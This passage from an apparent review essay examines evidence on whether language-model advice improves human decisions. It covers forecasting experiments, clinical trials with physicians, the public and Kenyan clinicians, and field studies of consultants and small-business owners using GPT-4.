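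Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a language model could help people with such forecasts. In November 2023, 991 online participants answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Each participant could chat with one of three assistants:

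- The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.
- The poor assistant was the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.
- The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

The next table gives each group's average error in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

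| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the scores implies a Hedges' g of roughly 0.35 for the good assistant and 0.5 for the poor one.

A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network had a large influence on this result. Some participants may have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. Users of the poor assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

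The poor assistant's help is still surprising, because its own answers to the six questions were between 13% and 471% too high when the researchers asked it directly. The good assistant's answers were closer on every question, with errors of 4% to 55%. Participants may have known so little about some of the quantities that even a bad estimate was a useful starting point. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with an assistant also made people think harder. Participants do not seem to have simply copied the answers. People with the poor assistant made the smallest errors on the number of flights, although its own forecast was off by 46% and the good assistant's by only 4%.

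More and less skilled forecasters benefited about equally, although the researchers measured skill with only three short questions. The assistants were better than a weak chatbot, but the experiment had no group without any AI, so it did not test whether they improve on unaided forecasting. The experiment also used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, in a version that could not search the internet.

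### AI and the best human forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI with people. The forecasting platform Metaculus (February 2026) expected AI to overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

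The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were doing about as well as the superforecasters, with differences small enough to be due to chance. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

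The claim of parity has weaknesses. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares current AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. As of August, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A decision-maker with access to such a market could therefore do as well by copying its price.

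These comparisons set AI against people, so they don't show whether a person with AI advice would beat the AI alone. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup may also have used AI themselves. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. He says the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

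### Whether humans and AI make different errors

Supervision can improve an AI's forecasts only if the human is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 models. They also tested how much combining human and AI forecasts would reduce the average squared error.

| | ForecastBench | Social-science experiments |
|---|---|---|
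| Correlation of errors | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Human alone | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| AI alone | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Human, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.0052 |
| Human, recalibrated, plus AI | 0.154 | 0.0051 |

Recalibrating means correcting the human forecasts with a formula, for example because they are usually too extreme. This correction alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding the AI's forecasts gained almost nothing. On ForecastBench, the AI's errors overlapped too much with the humans' errors for its forecasts to add much. On the social-science experiments, the errors overlapped much less, but the AI was far less accurate than the humans.

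The gain might be larger in practice, because Byun and Wilder used a cautious rule for people who do not know how good the AI is. Someone with a record of the AI's past forecasts could safely give it more weight. The ForecastBench figures look odd. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, giving every event a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25, half the human forecasters' error. The correlation of 0.96 between human and AI errors needs confirmation, because if the data had some outcomes the wrong way round, humans and AI would appear to share errors that neither had made.

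Asking a second AI may not add much independent information. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models from different companies forecast all 104 matches. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none gave more accurate probabilities than the betting market. Some of that agreement is unavoidable because everyone can see which team is the favourite, so it does not prove that the models' errors overlap as much.

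### Situations that neither has met

AI's success in forecasting tournaments is limited evidence of how well it forecasts unprecedented situations. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly short-term and often about regular data series. Few concern new geopolitical situations with little data.

Decision-makers also often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts believed AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions but had not yet measured the gap.

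An AI can reason about an event that has never happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system searched the web for five minutes and gave a 7% chance, partly because 50 years of work on vaccines had failed and few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness. A careful human would probably reason in a similar way, by breaking the problem into steps and looking for the closest precedents. Nobody will know the outcome until 2040, and even then one event can't show whether 7% was a good estimate.

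On present evidence, a situation that is new to both the human and the AI favours neither. The human has had no practice with feedback from which to develop an intuition, and the AI has no similar cases to draw on. Both may rely on the same misleading precedent, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

### When the AI's patterns no longer hold

When conditions change, an AI still applies patterns that used to work. The good assistant in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues may be an example. Its training data ended in April 2023, and its forecasts for December were 55% too low for the number of new AI papers and 49% too low for Bitcoin's computing power. Both quantities had been growing quickly, so outdated figures may explain part of the error.

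Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people can compensate for this. They trained simple AI models on only some kinds of cases and then tested them on others. Two models, which predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend, were trained only on defendants over about 25, so younger ones were unfamiliar. A third was trained to predict people's professions from long biographies and then also tested on short ones.

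The researchers recruited 1,296 online workers for each task. Most had some form of AI assistance, and a separate group worked without any. Random guesses about the defendants would have been right half the time.

| Task | Human alone, familiar cases | AI alone, familiar cases | Human alone, unfamiliar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
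| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and it nearly disappeared in the task involving defendants. But people with AI assistance never did significantly better than the AI alone.

The gap narrowed partly because the AI got worse. People were also about 5 points less accurate on younger defendants, who may be harder to predict. If human and AI errors were independent, people judging whether young defendants would break their release terms needed to settle only about 51% of disagreements correctly to achieve synergy, but even that was apparently difficult. They followed the AI's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones, but this pattern did not hold for the short biographies.

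The assistance showed the AI's answer and highlighted the facts behind it, which gave people little help in noticing when a case was unlike the training data. Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, but this did not improve their decisions. The participants were online workers with no experience of the courts, and a judge who had dealt with many young defendants might have done better.

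A changed environment therefore makes the AI less accurate without necessarily giving the human an advantage. The human gains one only by noticing the change and knowing what now happens instead. In the cockpit experiments, the gauges showed the right answer when the automated aid failed, but a forecaster may have nothing similar to check.

Replacing the AI with a method that adapts faster may work better than having a person correct it. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, forecasting that sales would be the same as the previous week's was more accurate than both the formula's forecasts and the planners' adjusted ones.

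## Doctors and patients advised by language models

In the forecasting experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, more and less skilled people gained about equally, but all were online participants. Medical trials of language models cover a much wider range of expertise, from cardiologists to people with no medical training. They also add a difficulty, because a chatbot usually has only the information the user types in, whereas the X-ray and mammography systems receive the image directly.

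### Physicians diagnosing with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual sources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and a random half could also use GPT-4.

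For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing which group an answer came from.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians who also had GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore found no clear gain from AI assistance, although it could have missed a moderate one. This result is surprising because people in the pooled experiments gained most from an AI that was better than they were.

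GPT-4 alone had some advantages. The researchers had refined its prompt, while the physicians wrote their own. A wrong entry on the answer form scored no worse than an empty box, which favours a program that fills in every box within seconds over a physician with about nine minutes per case. Clinicians had also prepared the cases, so the model never had to examine a patient or decide which facts to collect.

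None of this explains why physicians who could read GPT-4's answers did not score higher. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

The estimated gain differed little by training. It was 0.5 points for fully qualified physicians and 3 points for residents, who are still in specialist training. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month had an estimated gain of 5 points, and the rest had an estimated loss of 0.5 points. All of these estimates could be due to chance, so the trial provides little evidence about which physicians benefit.

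### A different result for treatment decisions

The same group ran a second trial, on decisions about what to do next for a patient (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). They gave 92 physicians up to five cases in an hour, again with or without GPT-4. One kind of question was how to follow up a lump in the lung that a scan had found by chance. The best plan may depend on whether the patient wants to avoid an invasive procedure or is likely to come back for another scan.

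Such questions have several reasonable answers, so for each case a panel of experts agreed on a list of them and assigned points to each. A score of 40% therefore does not mean poor care. Physicians scored 35.7% on average without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The adjusted gain was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), or about 0.4 standard deviations. GPT-4 thus improved physicians' scores (augmentation), but physicians using it did not outscore GPT-4 alone (no synergy).

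The second trial included some diagnostic questions, and the gain was 12 points on those and 6 points on treatment questions. These gains don't support the explanation that the results differed because GPT-4 helps more with treatment than with diagnosis. The two results may not conflict, since a true gain of about 5 points would fit both confidence intervals. The second trial also had nearly twice as many physicians and gave them basic instruction in using GPT-4.

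Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case in the second trial, so some of the gain may come from extra thought, and some may come from longer answers. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring did not penalize wrong answers and that language models write long answers, so a physician could have raised their score by copying more items from the model. The trial is good evidence that a model can help with ambiguous decisions by bringing up more considerations, but weaker evidence that physicians then choose a better plan.

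### Members of the public judging symptoms

People without medical training have more to learn from a language model than physicians do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without this training benefit from using one. In autumn 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems and imagined having them. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering.

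Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

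The table follows the correct diagnosis from the model to the user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the people who used a model. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the model users succeeded, nearly half of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing a response. Around 43% of all their choices were correct, compared with 49% to 65% when the models chose alone.

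The first loss occurred when users described the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models made mistakes too. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

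The second loss occurred when users decided which suggestions to keep. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users could hardly tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

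Real patients might do better or worse. They can feel their symptoms and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened, and they have no written description to pick the important facts out of.

The models' accuracy on medical licensing exam questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models, so a higher exam score would not show that a newer model has solved these problems. The researchers also replaced the human users with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than real people did, so testing a chatbot on them would have made it look much more useful than it was.

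### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

A clinic can avoid the first loss by connecting the model to the patient's record, so that nobody has to describe the case in a chat. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship.

Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, which rates it green, yellow or red. A green rating displays only a tick, and a yellow rating displays a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. A red rating, for serious concerns, opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

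*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for the main study period.

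| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel of physicians who rated the visits. The panel did not know which group each visit came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the ratings. A larger concern is that the panel saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was, and the largest reduction was in history-taking errors. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance.

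At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%. It stayed around 40% in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Over time, clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests that they learned from it. But because managers were tracking the alerts, clinicians also had a reason to write notes that would avoid triggering them.

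### A trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test of the same tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

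Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimate changed direction after adjustment, which is a reason for caution. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

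Experts again rated the clinicians' work as better with the tool, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Better decisions may have improved patients' health too little for this trial to detect, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The ratings may also partly reflect better notes. The trial began four days after the field study ended, so the control group probably included clinicians who had already learned from the tool.

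A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored the other 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Because so few alerts were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have come from clinicians relying too little on the alerts.

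Clinicians in the same network had also followed bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of the system. In 62% of the visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response. Yet of the 115 answers that contained a harmful recommendation, 67 affected the final notes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an answer counted as harmful if even one item in it was bad. Still, these clinicians ignored a lot of good advice and did not reliably reject bad advice. A follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

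### When the model's answer is wrong

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* looked at wrong advice more directly. Physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model gave a response the researchers call biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the reasoning did not help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio of 46 runs from 6 to nearly 6,000.

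These physicians rated the biased responses lower than others, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but this was not enough for them to correct the diagnosis. When a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting one leaves the other, but a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease still has to think of the right one.

Larger experiments with other kinds of AI confirm that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also lowered accuracy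 below the unaided level. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. General cardiologists' assessments contained fewer errors with the model than without it. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant false statements, which they usually caught. This figure excludes any false statements they missed, because they did the counting themselves.

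### Three parts of expertise

"Expertise" in these studies can mean knowledge of the subject, skill with the tool, or the ability to recognise a wrong answer. Knowledge of the subject determines how well someone decides alone. Skill with a chatbot includes giving it the relevant facts and asking useful questions. A senior physician who has never used a chatbot knows the subject and can probably recognise many wrong answers, but may lack skill with the tool.

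The earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases shows how each part changes the benefit. As before, human and AI errors are independent, and people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. But the AI's accuracy now depends on what the person tells it.

| Person | Alone | AI, with what the person tells it | Disagreements settled correctly | Together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 60 | 70 | 50% | 65 | +5 |
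| Knows the subject better | 80 | 70 | 50% | 75 | −5 |
| Uses the tool better | 60 | 90 | 50% | 75 | +15 |
| Recognises wrong answers better | 60 | 70 | 80% | 79 | +19 |
| Better at knowing the subject and recognising wrong answers | 80 | 70 | 80% | 86 | +6 |
| Better at all three | 80 | 90 | 80% | 93 | +13 |

Knowledge of the subject by itself reduces the benefit of AI assistance and can turn it into a loss, because the person has less to learn and more right answers to abandon. Skill with the tool and the ability to recognise wrong answers both increase the benefit. People who know a subject well usually also recognise more errors, so expertise can raise or lower the benefit overall. In the table, the person who is better at all three gains more than the beginner but less than someone who has only one of the two helpful skills, yet makes the best decisions.

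Some of the British public used GPT-4o, the same model behind the Kenyan clinical officers' AI Consult, but only the clinical officers clearly improved. The officers knew more medicine, which by itself should have made their gain smaller. But their software passed the patient's record to the model for them, and their training gave them some basis for judging its suggestions about drugs and tests. The comparison is loose, because the decisions and the measures also differed.

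Skill with the tool is the easiest of the three to replace with good design or training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation of a voice assistant for physicians, cites recent work in which language models seemed to help more when physicians had training in AI. But design did not remove the need for skill at Penda. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when an alert was too late to be useful, and Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

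### Why studies of expertise disagree

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians with AI advice. Most of the studies used images. Expertise was the most studied factor. Six studies found that AI improved the performance of non-experts more than that of experts, two found the opposite, and nine found similar effects for both groups.

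A count like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and the nine do not show that expertise makes no difference. In one of them, the first GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, neither residents nor qualified physicians clearly gained anything. In another, the chest X-ray experiment, experience did not predict who benefited, but a moderate effect remained possible. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* likewise found no significant difference between intermediate and senior physicians, but it included only 42 of them and could have missed a real difference.

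The studies also defined experts differently, usually by years of experience or level of training, and either measure can combine the three parts of expertise in any proportion. The review's other findings suggest that these parts have opposing effects on how much experts benefit from AI. In four of five studies, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful, which would reduce their benefit from good advice. In two studies, they were less likely to follow wrong advice, which would increase their overall benefit from AI. Non-experts should therefore gain more than experts when an AI is right most of the time, and less when it is often wrong.

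### What newer evidence changes

The 2026 trials weaken a conclusion people drew from the first GPT-4 trial, that language models don't improve doctors' decisions even when the models are better at the task. AI Consult improved the ratings of clinicians' decisions in two studies, and AMIE reduced cardiologists' errors. But these results are about the quality of decisions, and the one large trial that measured patients' health found no clear improvement.

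The trial with the British public also supports the conclusion that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well people will do with it. That trial used models from 2024, and the Kenyan trial used a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Better questions from the model and a clear indication of its most likely suggestion might reduce both of the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable than the individual trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found positive results in 121 of 140 studies, but most measured short-term performance on a task and few followed patients. It also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but synergy was uncommon and the effects varied with expertise. For language models, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis that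 found potential benefits on some tasks and considerable uncertainty. They also cite a count of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 19 were randomised trials using real patient data.

### When expertise changes the benefit

Experts should benefit less than non-experts when the advice is reliable and the system gets the facts without the user's help, because they already know most of what the advice contains, while a non-expert can gain a lot just by following it. Good alerts generated from a patient's record come close to meeting these conditions, although neither Kenyan study compared clinicians of different skill.

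Medical knowledge should increase the benefit of AI assistance when the user has to supply the facts, or when wrong answers are common and plausible. Most patients don't know which details separate a heart attack from a strained muscle, but a physician describing chest pain to a chatbot will mention them and will probably notice if the reply overlooks them.

Expertise makes little difference to the average when these effects cancel out, or when people at every level ignore the advice. A clinic can't tell which situation it is in from job titles or years of experience, but it could find out by testing staff on past cases with known answers. It would record how often staff are right alone, how often the model is right with the information they give it, and how often they end up with the right answer after disagreeing with it.

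## Consultants and small-business owners with open-ended problems

A clinic can test its staff on past cases because doctors usually learn the correct diagnosis eventually, but a shopkeeper who is losing customers has no such record of right answers and often no list of options. The usual view is that people should take the lead in decisions this ambiguous. Two field experiments from 2023 tested how advice from GPT-4 affects people making such decisions, and the results depend on which part of the decision is unclear.

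### Facts, options and goals

A café owner whose sales are falling may face ambiguity about facts, options and goals. She may not know whether customers have moved to the new bakery or are just spending less. She may not know what she could do about it, since nobody can list every possible menu, price or location. She may also be unsure whether she wants the highest profit or shorter hours.

AI advice should help an owner most with finding options, because it only has to include one good idea that she hadn't thought of, provided she can recognise it. It should help less with facts, where the AI depends on what she tells it, and with goals, where it can describe the choices but she has to decide what she wants.

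Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants two kinds of work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

| | Facts | Options | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants inventing a shoe | Matter little | Open | Fairly clear: impress the graders |
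| Consultants choosing a clothing brand | Misleading at first sight | Three brands | Clear: raise revenue |
| Kenyan business owners | Often unknown | Open | Mostly clear: earn more |

None of the three involves much ambiguity about goals. The Kenyan owners' goals were the least clear, since some may have preferred a steady income to a higher one, but the researchers measured only revenue and profit.

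### Tasks on which GPT-4 helped

The 758 consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on how to write prompts. About half of the consultants then did 18 tasks for a fictional footwear company. The tasks included thinking of shoes for a neglected market, choosing the best idea, naming it, planning its launch and writing a press release.

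According to the 2023 working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on a first task without AI improved on that score by 43%, and the others by 17%. Part of that gap may be due to luck on the first task.

These results fit the pooled experiments, in which AI did relatively well on creative tasks. But the graders judged only the written ideas, and nobody made or tried to sell the shoes. The ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were also more alike, which is a problem for a company that wants 50 different ideas but not for a consultant who needs one good one.

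### A case on which GPT-4 was wrong

The other consultants advised an imaginary clothing company whose chief executive wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete and seemed to favour one brand, but details in the interviews changed the meaning of the figures, and the two sources together supported a different brand. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given all the material, would argue plausibly for the wrong brand.

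In a made-up example, a spreadsheet shows that a company's children's brand grew by 20%, more than its other two brands. In an interview, a sales manager mentions that a single school bought uniforms for all its pupils this year and won't need more for a while. The brand would have shrunk without that order.

| | Correct brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

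Across the two GPT-4 groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those working without AI. Among consultants who would have chosen correctly alone, having GPT-4 must have caused at least one in six to go wrong in the group without the introduction, and at least one in four in the group with it. The difference between the two groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the introduction protected anyone.

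The consultants had the information they needed in the same spreadsheet and interviews as the AI, and most people could find the answer without help. Skitka's students with an automated aid also had the information they needed, on their gauges, and overlooked it in much the same way.

This is only one task, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 would fail at it. A firm therefore could not judge whether GPT-4 was worth having by weighing the gain on the other 18 tasks against the loss on this one.

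Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI does well a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. Writing a press release and choosing between three brands are both ordinary work for a consultant, and it isn't obvious which one to do without GPT-4.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés, through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Average profit was about 19,500 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $120.

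A random half of the owners could send questions over WhatsApp to an assistant based on GPT-4. It replied with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The control group received links to business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used, as the researchers expected. The comparison was therefore close to one between AI and no help. Because both groups received something, owners in the control group had less reason to report their results differently.

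The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over about two months. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They had decided in advance to compare owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial with those whose businesses were doing worse.

| Owners | Effect of the AI assistant | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
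| All | No clear effect | 32% |
| Previously below the median | Nearly 10% worse | Under 1% |
| Previously above the median | Over 15% better | 7% |

The percentage effects come from the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, which says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited". The probabilities come from its appendix. Correcting for testing several effects raises the probability for the stronger businesses to 9%. The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is therefore better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

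Weaker businesses with AI did worse than weaker businesses in the control group. Bad luck before the trial can't explain this difference because it would have affected both groups. But the figures rely on owners' reports of their own earnings.

The consultants' shoe tasks showed the opposite pattern, as people who started out worse gained more. Otis and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments mostly used well-defined tasks on which AI suggestions were uniformly good or uniformly bad, so the user's judgement made little difference. Business advice is more mixed. Suppose an assistant gives ten suggestions. Three would raise profit by 10%, three would lower it by 10% and four would change nothing. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average. An owner who picks a good suggestion half the time and a bad one a tenth of the time gains 4% on average, and one with the reverse record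 loses 4%. The average effect across these last two owners is zero, even though the assistant changed both businesses' profits.

### Did the owners choose different advice?

The researchers' explanation, which that example illustrates, is that both groups received similar advice but followed different parts of it. The first half of this explanation has good support. About 90% of the weaker group and 86% of the stronger group asked the assistant something. The median number of messages was 9 in one group and 8 in the other, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice. The groups also asked about similar topics, and no topic's share of the questions differed between them by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

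The evidence about which advice owners followed comes from their own descriptions of the changes they made. Otis and colleagues argue that weaker owners followed generic suggestions, such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as a source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports their explanation that the generic changes did damage by reducing margins and raising costs without bringing in enough new business.

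| Share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | Without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker businesses | 41% | +12 points |
| Stronger businesses | 55% | −5 points (could be chance) |

The assistant did lead weaker owners to discount and advertise more, but only about as much as stronger owners without AI, who were doing well. So these tactics can't be bad for every business. They may be bad for one that sells the wrong product or already has thin margins, but the trial didn't measure whether each change suited the business that made it.

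Stronger owners with the assistant also used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", to describe their changes. This fits the idea that they made more specific changes, although the difference from the weaker group is borderline significant.

Another result points to a different explanation. Access to the assistant raised the share of stronger owners who mentioned it when describing their changes by about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points among weaker owners, which could be chance. The stronger owners may have acted on the advice more often, rather than choosing better from it, or people may give the AI credit when business is going well.

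The weaker owners' losses are better established than the reason for them. Otis and colleagues planned the comparison of stronger and weaker businesses in advance, but they describe the text analysis as exploratory. An early version of their paper attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, but later versions dropped that explanation.

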